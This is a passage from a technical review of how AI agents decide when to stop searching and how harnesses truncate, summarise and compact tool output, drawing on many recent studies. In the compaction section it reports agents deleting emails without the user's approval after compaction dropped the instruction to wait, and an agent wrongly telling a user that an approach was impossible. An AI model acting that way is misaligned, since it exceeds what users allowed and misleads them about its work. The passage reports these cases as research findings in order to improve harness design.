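The model followed the rule only when it had both the probabilities and room to reason. We can infer little about its reasoning from the 23%, since no agent could know which box to favour without the probabilities. The 20% is more informative because the model had all the information it needed in those runs. In one of them, the probabilities were 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and the discount was 0.2. The model verified the least likely box, then the most likely one, and finally guessed the third. Guessing the second box immediately would have been worth 0.68, whereas after two verifications even a correct guess was worth only 0.04.

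Real tasks don't come with probabilities, so Ding and colleagues estimated them and added them to the prompt. They next tested the model on 1,000 factual questions it could answer from memory or after one retrieval. Retrieval is worthwhile when the chance of being right afterwards, multiplied by the discount, is at least the chance of being right from memory. They estimated the chance of being right from memory by asking the model for its confidence and correcting that figure using results from other questions. The correction reduced the expected calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. The model got only 22.6% of the questions right from memory, so most of the original error must have been overconfidence. An agent that relied on the uncorrected figures would often skip a retrieval it needed.

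With the corrected estimates, the model retrieved more often when retrieval reduced the reward only a little and less often when it reduced the reward a lot. Without them, it tended to answer whenever it had a plausible candidate. However, the average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. A single retrieval also multiplied the reward by a discount factor between 0.1 and 0.65, a loss of at least 35%. With discounts that large, never retrieving earned more than always retrieving (0.226 versus 0.213), although always retrieving gave more than twice as many correct answers. Most people who ask an agent to look something up would discount the answer much less for a search.

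In the last experiment, the agent had to read a data file without knowing its format, such as whether commas or semicolons separated the values. It could test features of the format one at a time or run code based on a guess. A small separate model used the filename to estimate the probabilities of different formats. Agents trained without these probabilities always ran tests before their first attempt at code, regardless of the relative penalties for testing and running code. Agents trained with them sometimes tried the code first, and their average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the others. The advantage was statistically significant only when the penalty for running code was no larger than the penalty for a test.

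Misleading probabilities were worse than uninformative ones. The reward was 0.203 when the researchers assigned 95% probability to wrong formats and 0.251 when they made all formats equally likely. The agent still got 94% of its final answers right with the misleading probabilities, probably because code that assumes the wrong format tends to fail visibly and the agent can try again. An agent that reports the wrong end date for a contract gets no error message to prompt another try.

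### When a failed search hides what it found

In all these models, the searcher knows the odds or receives an estimate of them. In *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations*, Lehrer and Li (2026) study a searcher who has to learn the odds from partly hidden results. All the boxes come from the same distribution, which may be good or poor. If a box beats the best reward so far, the searcher sees its exact value. Otherwise the observation is censored, and the searcher learns only that the box was no better.

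A job applicant is in this position, because a rejection doesn't reveal how close the application came. In the paper's example, jobs are worth between 1 and 4, the applicant has a job worth 2, and each application costs 1. In a good market, an application has an 80% chance of leading to a better job and an expected gain of 1.2. In a poor market, the chance is 20% and the expected gain is 0.3. The applicant initially believes there is a 5% chance that the market is poor.

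A rejection has a probability of 0.8 in the poor market and 0.2 in the good one, so each rejection multiplies the odds of a poor market by four.

| Rejections so far | Probability that the market is poor | Expected gain from applying again | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.16 | apply |
| 1 | 17% | 1.04 | apply |
| 2 | 46% | 0.79 | stop |

The applicant stops when the expected gain from one more application falls below its cost. A searcher who is still learning can't always use this short-sighted rule, because the next result might show that the boxes are better than expected and make further searching worthwhile. Lehrer and Li work out when the searcher can ignore this possibility. A good result makes the searcher more optimistic but also gives them a better reward to fall back on, which reduces the gain from further search. If the second effect always outweighs the first,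 the short-sighted rule is optimal. Censoring makes this condition easier to meet because it hides details that could change the searcher's beliefs a lot. Censoring doesn't make the searcher better off, since someone who saw every value could ignore the extra detail.

Truncated tool output has a similar effect on beliefs, because a run of searches with no useful result makes an agent think there is little left to find. But Lehrer and Li's searcher misses only results that are no better than its current one, whereas truncation usually removes text by position and so can remove the best result. Their searcher also knows how the censoring works and allows for it, which an agent can't do if nobody has told it about the truncation.

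Suppose that, in the job example, a recruitment website silently loses half of the better offers. "Nothing better" now comes back 90% of the time in a poor market and 60% of the time in a good one, so each such result should multiply the odds of a poor market by 1.5 instead of four. After two of them, the probability of a poor market is 11%, but an applicant who doesn't know about the fault believes it is 46%. If the applicant could now apply directly to employers at the same cost, the expected gain would be 1.10, enough to make another application worthwhile, but the applicant calculates a gain of 0.79 and gives up.

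### Whether people stop too early

Psychologists have used the secretary problem to study when people stop searching. An employer interviews applicants in random order, can rank each one only against those already seen, and must accept or reject each one on the spot. To have the best chance of hiring the top applicant, the employer should reject roughly the first 37% and then hire the next one who is better than all of them. In experiments published in 1997, Darryl Seale and Amnon Rapoport found that people tended to stop too early. They suggested that participants weighed the time spent searching against the benefit of continuing, whereas the standard problem ignores that time.

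Stopping a little early does little harm in this problem. With many applicants, an employer who rejects only the first 25% still has a 35% chance of hiring the best one, compared with 37% for the optimal strategy, so even a small cost of interviewing could justify stopping earlier. The result has limited relevance to search agents because they can usually return to an earlier answer, as Pandora can.

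### What the theory needs and agents lack

To apply these stopping rules, an agent must know what a search costs relative to what the answer is worth. If costs are uncertain but vary independently of everything else, Weitzman notes that the average cost is enough. But the agent seldom knows how much the answer is worth. If a correct end date were worth ten times as much to the manager, opening a file would cost 0.005 on the same scale and the reservation value would rise from 0.75 to 0.975, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right would no longer be good enough. Telling agents these values doesn't ensure that they use them. When Zhang and colleagues told agents that each call cost 0.05 and a correct answer earned 1, the smaller models still searched until their last permitted action, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of the evidence.

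The rules also require an estimate of how likely each source is to help. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) shows that a system can learn this as it goes in a simpler setting, where a language model writes several answers to the same prompt and keeps the best. The method stops when the best score so far exceeds a deliberately high estimate of the reservation value, so early uncertainty leads to extra attempts rather than a premature stop. It matched the quality of a fixed number of attempts while making 15–35% fewer. Early attempts help predict later ones because they all come from the same model and prompt, but an agent moving from a database to an email archive can't assume that one resembles the other.

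The hardest requirement to meet is an accurate estimate of the current answer's value. Kalayci and colleagues use a separate reward model to score every attempt. A search agent usually has no such scorer, so the model that produced the answer must also estimate its value, and it has seen only what the harness delivered.

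## How tool output is cut before the model reads it

A tool result can lose content at several points. The source may return only some of the matches. The tool wrapper, the code that connects a tool to the agent, may drop fields. The harness may cut the text to a maximum length, and later it may delete the result from the conversation to make room.

These losses add up. In the contract example, the database returned 100 of 250 records. Suppose each record takes 400 characters and the harness passes on only the first 30,000. The model then receives 75 records, which contain about 9 of the 30 renewal clauses. If the harness later deletes that result, the model keeps only what it wrote down about those 75 records.

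Harnesses limit tool output because a large result can crash the agent. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) describes a user asking an agent built with the CrewAI framework for one database record. The agent retrieved ten thousand, the harness added them all to the prompt, and the next request exceeded the context window and crashed the agent. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, sets out 30 design decisions for harnesses. One resulting rule, meant for every harness, is that a tool result should be non-empty, limited in size and kept.

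### Losses at the source and in the wrapper

In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for information lost before a result reaches the harness. They studied ToolUniverse, a collection of wrappers that lets agents query scientific databases. Each wrapper sends requests to a database's API and turns the responses into something the agent can read.

They call a failure silent if the tool call appears to succeed but returns information that is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task, and nothing adequately discloses this to the agent or the user. For example, the failure is silent if an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent presents them as "the records". A timeout that the agent reports is a loud failure.

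A language model compared each database's website, documentation, API and wrapper, and listed suspected gaps. An agent running a small Gemini model then answered queries aimed at those gaps, without instructions to check whether its results were complete. Two of the researchers reviewed 198 test cases from 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 silent failures.

Of the 91 problems, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. The researchers could not determine the source of three, and the rest came from the databases themselves or from the agent's misreading of what it received. Missing data or fields were the most common problem, occurring 38 times. For example, the API of BV-BRC, a genome database, returns quality measures for each genome, but the wrapper removes them, so the agent can't tell a good genome from a poor one. Searches of EMDB, an archive of electron microscopy data with more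 than 61,000 entries, return at most 1,000 rows. In a test on CTIS, the European Union's register of clinical trials, the agent misjudged how complete its results were because they came in pages.

The agent usually reported loud failures, such as a refused login, but often said nothing about possible truncation.

Singh and colleagues aimed their tests at suspected gaps, so they warn against reading the 91 failures in 198 cases as a typical rate. Their count also includes functions that a website offers but its API lacks, such as a statistical analysis in ChIP-Atlas. In those cases, the agent loses a capability rather than part of a result. The split between API and wrapper still matters for repairs. A larger context window or a harness that passes on more output can't restore a field that the wrapper has already removed.

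### Prefix, middle and row-aware cuts

When a tool result is too long, the harness has to select which part to keep. For example, the 100 contract records from earlier, at 400 characters each, total 40,000 characters, which is over a limit of 30,000.

A prefix cut keeps the start of the text. The model receives records 1 to 75 and nothing after them.

A middle cut keeps the start and the end. If it splits the limit evenly, the model receives records 1 to 37 and 64 to 100, plus half a record on each side of the gap. This suits program logs, which often have the command at the top and the error at the bottom. It is little help with a list, because the middle records are as likely to matter as any others.

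A row-aware cut removes only whole records or lines, so everything that remains is readable. It still loses 25 of the 100 contracts, but the harness can count what it removed and tell the model.

Prefix cuts do the most damage when a result contains several lists. Many tools return JSON, a text format that labels each piece of data with a name called a key, and a program normally writes the keys in the same order every time. If the database returned a list of supplier names and addresses followed by a list of renewal terms, a prefix cut could keep every address and delete every renewal term. Which evidence survives depends on the order in which the programmer wrote the keys, and that order may have nothing to do with importance. A row-aware cut can avoid this by shortening each list, so that the model receives some rows of both.

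Order also matters within a single list. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) points out that the usual file-search commands list matches in the order they walk through folders, not by relevance. Across 500 coding tasks, the file the agent needed came first in only 24% of lists. Ranking the files by how many words they shared with the task raised this to 36%.

However, moving the right file to the top did not help the models choose it. The researchers tested five models on 100 tasks where the list contained the file. Ranking put it first in about 70% of the lists instead of 50%, yet no model's accuracy changed by more than 3 percentage points. Petrova and colleagues conclude that a file needs to be in the part the model receives, and that its rank within that part hardly matters. The test supports the claim about rank more directly, because it did not compare lists with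 and without the right file. If they are correct, a harness builder should worry more about where the delivered text ends than about its order.

### A third of results cut, with the window almost empty

Sehgal and colleagues measured these losses in an agent that diagnoses faults in running software. The agent reads traces, which are detailed records of activity in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Its harness applied a prefix cut to any result longer than 6,000 characters.

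In 720 runs, the agent's tools returned 11,189 results. The harness cut 3,827 of them (34%) short, and every cut left broken JSON. The model's 400,000-token window had plenty of room for the missing text, since the largest prompt in any run was about 23,000 tokens, or 5.75% of the window. Monitoring only how full the window was would not have revealed the cuts.

Some of the cut results contained two lists of containers, the isolated packages in which the monitored programs ran. The list early in the text reached the model in 99.3% of 742 calls, while the later list reached it in 4.7%.

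The evidence appeared in the early list if a fault started a new process during the trace, but only in the late list if the fault was in a container that was already running. Across two test applications, the agent correctly diagnosed 40 to 55 of 60 faults of the first type and 0 to 24 of 60 of the second.

The researchers then applied both a prefix cut and a row-aware cut to 864 recorded results from 31 runs. The prefix cut broke every result over the limit, while the row-aware cut broke none. The damage was mostly to output from tools that return lists, with half of the process listings broken, compared with 1% of small summaries. Only 2.5% of all calls in this set were affected, which helps explain why nobody had noticed the problem.

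### The experiment and its failed prediction

The accuracy gap closely matched the pattern of deletion, but the cut may not have caused it, because faults in containers that are already running could be harder to see in kernel traces. The improvement after the researchers repaired the cut is also weak evidence that the cut was the cause, because they added two new analysis tools at the same time.

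They therefore ran an experiment that restored only the prefix cut and kept the model, tools and task the same. They wrote down their predictions before each set of runs. The table covers faults that started a new process. All figures except the correct answers are medians per run.

| Condition | Correct diagnoses | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations | Findings per computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
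| Row-aware cut (repaired) | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 |
| Prefix cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 |
| Prefix cut, keys in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 |
| Keys in reverse order, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 |

With the keys in their usual order, the list naming the process at fault came early, so cutting off the end of the output did not remove it. The researchers predicted that reversing the keys would remove this list and lower accuracy. The list was removed, and the process appeared in none of the listings the model received, but the agent still named it in all 15 runs.

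The agent had found the process at fault another way. That process was the most active in the trace, accounting for 14% of all kernel events, so it appeared in the first few rows when the agent computed its own tables and sorted them by activity. Those rows remain when truncation keeps only the start of the output.

Cutting the tool output made the agent do more work. Tool calls rose by 28% with the prefix cut and by 43% when the keys were also reversed. The number of computations roughly doubled, while the number of findings stayed at 11. Reversing the keys without cutting the output caused no extra work.

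In this experiment, missing evidence led to more searching, whereas the agent in the contract example stopped early. One possible reason is that JSON cut off halfway through a record is visibly broken, which gives the agent a reason to try again that it wouldn't have if the result ended neatly after 100 records. If so, a row-aware cut that doesn't report how many rows it removed could be harder to notice than one that ignores row boundaries.

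The experiment could have detected only a large drop in accuracy. Each condition used at most five recordings, with up to three runs on each, and the repaired agent was already right in 14 of 15 runs. The researchers' first scoring program mistakenly gave credit whenever the agent mentioned the process at fault, which raised one condition's score from 2 of 15 to 14 of 15. They found the mistake after 46 runs and then counted only the process the agent named as its answer.

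### A fault with no second route

The researchers next looked for a case where the agent couldn't work around the lost output. They used a trace from a real deployment of 21 containers, one of which was short of processor time. That container was one of five similar Java containers, each accounting for about 1.4% of kernel events, so sorting by activity would not single it out.

The container listing for this trace was 33,370 characters long, more than five times the limit. After the prefix cut, the model received 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 records in the late list, where the evidence was.

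Three early attempts to measure the effect on accuracy failed because the agent could not solve the problem even with the cut repaired. The researchers then gave the agent's helpers more turns. The agent named the right container in 3 of 6 runs with the repair and in none of the 5 runs with the prefix cut. Each of those 5 runs received 10 to 14 broken results.

Sehgal and colleagues don't claim this settles the question. Three of the six repaired runs were also wrong, for reasons unrelated to missing data, and all the runs used one trace. If the cut made no difference, chance alone would put all three correct answers in the repaired group about 12% of the time. The whole study covers one harness, one model and one kind of task. It shows that the prefix cut deleted the evidence, but not how much of the accuracy gap in the original 720 runs came from that deletion. To find out, the researchers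 plan to use a type of fault that the repaired agent can reliably diagnose and that leaves evidence in only one place.

### Default limits in agent software

Sehgal and colleagues also read the code of seven agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents. Two cut tool output by position: LangChain's core library keeps the first 500 characters, and smolagents removes the middle of anything longer than 20,000 characters. Three don't cut tool output, so the context window is the only limit. Another cuts only the records it keeps for developers. The last has a component for running commands that cuts output by whole lines and notifies the model when it does.

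Released coding agents also limit tool output, and these limits change often. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* described how Claude Code, its coding agent, removed the middle of a command's output when it exceeded a limit. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Tools reference* described how Claude Code treated output from successful commands differently from output from failed ones. The December 2026 version keeps that distinction and gives the limits for reading files.

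| What Claude Code returns | Default limit | What the model gets beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a successful command | about 30,000 characters | a short preview and the path of a saved file |
| Output of a failed command | about 10,000 characters | the start and the end, with no saved file |
| Contents of a text file | 25,000 tokens | the first page, with a notice that it is partial |
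| Contents of a text file over 256 KB | refused by default | an error advising the model to read a portion or search |

The difference between successful and failed commands could matter when an agent is debugging. A test suite normally reports failure when any test fails, so a long log with the relevant error in the middle gets the smaller limit and no saved copy. Some harmless results also count as failures, such as when `cmp`, which compares two files, finds that they differ. The limits on files are easier for the agent to handle because it receives a notice or an error in each case. Anthropic says that since version 2.1.296 the model can also request a whole large file in one call, if it fits in the remaining context window.

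OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* for Codex shows a setting that limits how much of each tool output the agent stores, with 12,000 tokens as the example value. The same limit originally applied to every tool. *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable* (2026) reports that the release added separate limits for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. A developer can now allow a long database result without allowing equally long output from every other tool.

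How often tool output is cut depends on the limit and on how long results usually are. SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, allows 100,000 characters by default. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 56,164 tool outputs and found truncation notices in only 518 (0.92%), but 367 of the 600 runs contained at least one. Agents that query business software can exceed a limit far more often. In the logs that Petrova and colleagues studied, 37% of calls to one project-management tool and 28% of calls to a code-review tool returned more than 8,000 tokens.

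Many teams can't measure how much output they lose to truncation because they don't record the original length. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes a test on deepagents, another agent framework. The researchers lowered the tool output limit from 100,000 bytes to 30,000 on 12 coding tasks, saw no change in cost, and at first concluded that truncation had no effect. They later withdrew that conclusion, partly because their logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so they couldn't tell whether any output had reached the lower limit.

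### Removing older results

The harness may later remove a result that reached the model intact, because the result uses tokens again on every call. In one comparison by Sehgal and colleagues, keeping 150,000 characters of history instead of 80,000 increased a run's token use from 303,000 to 545,000.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agent systems, most of them for coding. Seven use a language model to summarise older history when the conversation reaches a certain length. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, does this when the history passes 50% of the model's token limit, and keeps the most recent 30% word for word. Claude Code does it when about 13,000 tokens remain. Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal research system, never removes anything.

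OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, also has an optional setting that removes old tool outputs. It keeps the newest 40,000 tokens of output and deletes older output only if that frees more than 20,000 tokens. An agent that read the first page of contracts early in a long run could therefore lose it after reading enough other files. It would still have any notes it had made, but it couldn't check them against the records without running the query again.

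Deleting old tool output seems to do little harm in coding tasks. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of managing history, with context windows from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. When the harness removed nothing, a run ended with an error once it outgrew the window. Replacing old tool outputs with short placeholders prevented many of these failures, and the benefit was largest in the smallest windows. Letting models recover the deleted outputs did not improve accuracy further, and they rarely did so.

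This result may not apply to an agent that must compile a complete list. A coding agent can usually reopen a file when it needs a detail, and it can run tests to check its changes. An agent that has lost the first page of a list of contracts has no test that would reveal a missing contract.

Evidence can also disappear when an agent divides its work among helpers. Sehgal and colleagues examined 554 helpers in another set of runs. Of these, 51% stopped at exactly their turn limit, which suggests that many ran out of turns before finishing. Helpers also had to choose to pass on their results, and 98 of them passed on nothing.

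## Summaries, previews and saved files in place of the full output

Instead of cutting a long tool output, a harness can use a model to summarise it, or it can save the full text to a file and give the agent a short preview or table of contents. It can also compact the agent's history, usually by replacing older messages and outputs with a summary. These methods differ in who decides what matters and how much information is available at the time.

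| Substitute | Who decides what matters | When | Can the agent get the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written summary of an output | the summarising model | before the agent reads anything | only if the harness kept the original |
| Preview or table of contents, with the full text in a file | a fixed rule selects the preview, and the agent selects what to open | the rule in advance, the agent once it knows what it needs | yes |
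| Compaction of the history | usually the agent's own model, writing a summary | when the context window is nearly full | usually not |

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, describe a summary as a prediction about what the rest of the session will need. *KVMem* (2026) explains that no such prediction is safe, because two different histories can produce the same summary, and from then on the model can't tell them apart. If a contract requires 30 days' notice to cancel in one run and 90 days in another, but both histories are summarized as "twelve contracts renew automatically", later reasoning can't recover the notice period.

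### What summaries omit and exaggerate

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described whole categories instead of the people studied, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

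One trial, for example, concluded that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in this group. That sentence omits the doses, the duration, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it adds a claim about safety.

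Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made every model's summaries worse, except Claude's. The Claude models' summaries were also the closest to the originals, and did not differ from them to a statistically significant degree. On full medical articles, summaries by three GPT and DeepSeek models had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion, compared with expert summaries written for a medical journal's digest.

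Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted are slight, such as "was associated with" becoming "is associated with", which few readers would notice. The newest models they tested also date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models.

Summaries written by people can exaggerate too. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model to rate how strongly papers state their main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than discussion sections, so an agent that can open only the abstract will tend to see the stronger version.

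Models often drop doubts when they shorten notes. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 uncertain claims in two forms, one with the doubt in brackets, as in "(unconfirmed)", and one with it in a field labelled "CERTAINTY". Models then compressed each claim along with other notes. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to fit eight notes into 25 words, it recorded 28% of the bracketed claims as plain fact, compared with 11% of the labelled ones. Across the two tightest word limits, labels raised the share of claims that kept their doubt from 14% to 30% with Haiku and from 41% to 56% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer bracketed remarks did no better than short ones.

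Those limits are harsher than most agents face. Still, an agent that has read 100 of 250 contracts might do well to record that on a separate, labelled line instead of in brackets after its findings.

Omissions are harder to count because someone has to decide what a summary should have included. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions from 25 model-written summaries of hospital stays. They agreed on at least one clinically important omission in 24 of the summaries. But they agreed on only 71 of the 141 omissions that at least one of them considered important. If experts disagree this much, a model summarizing without the reader's question can easily leave out something the reader needs.

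Summaries also represent minority opinions less well than others. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of 1,000 opinions on each of two public questions, and every model did worse on self-described minority opinions. There is weaker evidence that summaries play down negative findings. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 outputs about clinical trials from 1 to 3, where 3 means fully faithful. The average score for selective reporting was 2.71, which suggests only a slight bias towards favourable results. Unsupported claims were a much bigger problem, with an average score of 1.55.

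Checking citations won't reveal what a claim leaves out. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) points out that a claim can smooth over omitted information even when every cited document supports it.

### When the agent doesn't open the file

Saving the full text to a file avoids these errors only if the agent reads it. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, tested this with PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. They gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions whose answers they had confirmed by running the program. The same input always produces the same output, so they could re-run all 11,007 of the agents' simulator calls and work out where each run went wrong.

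Every simulation produced a report. The harness either pasted it into the prompt, up to 100,000 characters, or saved it to a file and gave the agent a table of contents. An agent could also tell the simulator to write selected quantities to a separate file, which showed the same values with more digits.

One multiple-choice question asked for the pH of a solution. The tool's main report gave 2.751, one of the options, but GPT-5.1 never opened it. The model read a separate file it had requested, found 2.75065, cut off the last two digits and chose 2.750. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence substitution, where an agent answers from an output it defined itself without opening the tool's main report.

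For questions with numerical answers, they divided each run into three stages:

- Build: did any of the agent's simulations produce the correct value?
- Exposure: if so, did the agent receive that value, from either file?
- Closure: if it received the value, did it choose the matching answer?

In the table, accuracy covers all 158 questions and the three stages cover the 137 numerical ones.

| Model | How the agent got the report | Report unopened | Build | Exposure | Closure | Accuracy |
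|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | pasted in | 0% | 53% | 99% | 94% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | table of contents | 53% | 55% | 85% | 85% | 56% |
| GPT-5.1 | table of contents and instruction to use the report | 2% | 51% | 92% | 99% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | pasted in | 0% | 65% | 97% | 95% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | table of contents | 60% | 63% | 91% | 82% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | table of contents and instruction to use the report | 0% | 63% | 95% | 99% | 67% |
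| GPT-5.4 | pasted in | 0% | 74% | 96% | 99% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | table of contents | 42% | 80% | 91% | 89% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | table of contents and instruction to use the report | 0% | 79% | 97% | 99% | 82% |

Multiplying the success rates of the three stages gives the share of runs in which the agent computed the right value, saw it and used it. For GPT-5.2, this share fell from 60% with the report pasted in to 47% with a table of contents. The agent ran its simulations about equally well in both cases, so almost all of the drop came from exposure and closure.

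To confirm that delivery was the cause, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on each of 131 questions. They continued each run from that point three times with the report pasted in and three times with the table of contents. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents, a difference of 9.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5).

The remedy was to tell the agent that the report was authoritative and to take its answer from it. All three GPT models then opened the report almost every time, and when they saw the correct value, they chose it about 99% of the time. GPT-5.2 returned to roughly its earlier accuracy, while GPT-5.1 remained about five points below its own.

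An instruction to round carefully did not help. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 still left the report unopened in about half of their runs and cut off digits in 31 of the 44 cases where doing so led to a wrong option. Pasting in every report that fitted and using a table of contents only for longer ones worked about as well as naming the report, and it doesn't require the harness builder to know which file is authoritative.

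Across all runs, the table of contents lowered GPT-5.1's score by 11.3 points and GPT-5.2's by 7.9 points, although the drop for GPT-5.2 was not statistically significant after correction for testing five models. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no detectable net loss. Sonnet did not open the report in only about a tenth of its runs, and it cut off digits in only 1 of 35 cases where doing so would have given a wrong answer.

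Like the other GPT models, GPT-5.4 made errors by ignoring the report when it was given a table of contents. Its accuracy didn't reflect these errors because it also ran better simulations, which offset them. Once it was told which file to use, it scored higher than it had with the report pasted in.

The size of these losses depends on the test. Many of the answer options differed only in the last digit, though 2.75065 would be accurate enough for most work. In a version without options, GPT-5.4 did not open the report on 97 of 145 questions, and its answers were close enough on 57% of those, compared with 65% when it read the report.

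The habit is more worrying when the agent's own file lacks something the report contains. In the study, agents also sometimes answered from a file that listed a different quantity from the one in the question. A contract agent would make the same mistake if it exported only the fields it expected to need and never opened the contracts.

Other comparisons of file delivery give mixed results. Zhang and colleagues cite one in which saving search results as files lowered accuracy in nine of ten combinations of harness and model. In another, saving a database's structure as files slightly helped leading models but hurt open-weight ones.

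### Compacting the agent's own history

Compaction can remove the user's instructions as well as evidence. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but to wait for the user's approval before deleting any. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the harness compacted its history. After compaction, when the user told it only to continue, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary omitted the instruction to wait.

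The researchers then inserted similar instructions into long conversations and tested several compaction methods, which kept 17% of the instructions on average. On one set of conversations, the best methods kept about 90% of the instructions at 10,000 tokens, but fewer as the history grew to 100,000. Extracting the instructions into a separate list, which the harness added after the summary, preserved more than 90% of them.

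In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found much better retention in real coding sessions, where summaries kept 81% of 269 instructions. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller models and put their instructions into unrelated conversations, which probably made the instructions look less important.

In the real sessions, summaries dropped only 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. "Check every page before you answer" is an instruction about how to work, so compaction may remove the rule meant to prevent a premature stop.

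Losses accumulate because each summary builds on the previous one. Salle and colleagues also used a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of these rules, the tenth left out 1.9 and the thirtieth left out 2.7.

Compacting the history early often didn't lower task scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each performed about equally well whether the harness compacted their history early or late. But GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 with the earliest compaction, and it fell further, to about 0.24, when the full history was saved to a file.

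Salle and colleagues argue that compaction does little harm on these benchmarks because the agent's work stays on disk, where the agent can reread what the summary left out. They cite other researchers' results for a GPT-5 agent with compaction, which scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web search, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. Compiling a complete list of contracts is more like OOLONG-Pairs than BrowseComp-Plus.

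Summaries can also introduce false information. Many compaction prompts call for decisions and next steps, so the summaries mix what the tools returned with the summarising model's own plans. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined 667 such summaries from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. They estimate that at most 18% of all entries, but as many as 68% of the to-do items, had no basis in a tool output or an earlier summary.

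Researchers traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on a specific entry in a summary, and the tool outputs supported only 4 of those entries. A few entries presented a partial result as complete, which gives an agent a false reason to stop. Deleting unsupported entries raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points.

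Woolford and Suzuki describe a case in which compaction seems to have reversed a finding. A coding agent had worked out how to do exactly what its user wanted, but the harness compacted its history before the agent built anything. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. When the researchers replayed the session without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs.

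The agent had stated the plan explicitly only in its reasoning, which the harness's default summariser doesn't receive. Keeping all the agent's visible messages word for word preserved the plan about twice as often as a summary did. Woolford and Suzuki designed this method themselves and tested it only on this session.

### What summarising saves

Harnesses accept these risks partly because every output left in the prompt adds to the cost of each later call. *TurnCost* gives a rule for when it pays to have a cheaper model summarise an output. If the summary is very short, it saves money once the number of remaining calls exceeds

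(cheaper model's input price) / (main model's price for cached input).

Providers usually charge about a tenth of the normal price for cached input, which is text they have already processed. With prices of $0.15 and $0.30 per million tokens, the ratio is 0.5, so one more call is enough to break even.

The amount saved may still be trivial. The first 100 contract records come to roughly 10,000 tokens. At these prices, replacing them with a 500-token summary saves about 0.3 cents per call, or 11 cents over 40 calls. The summary isn't worth making if it adds a 1% chance of a mistake that costs the manager more than about $11.

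Shortening most outputs would save even less. In the 600 coding runs that *TurnCost* analysed, the median output had between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the model and harness. Using a cheaper model to summarise outputs increased the total cost in half of the settings. The number of calls explained 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), while average output size explained only 4%. A summary that forces the agent to repeat a search can therefore easily cost more than it saves.

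Models' limited attention is a better reason to summarise. Salle and colleagues cite research showing that models use material in the middle of a long prompt poorly, and that they perform worse as prompts grow, even when the relevant text is present. They also report Anthropic's finding that clearing old tool outputs improved results on an internal search test by 29%.

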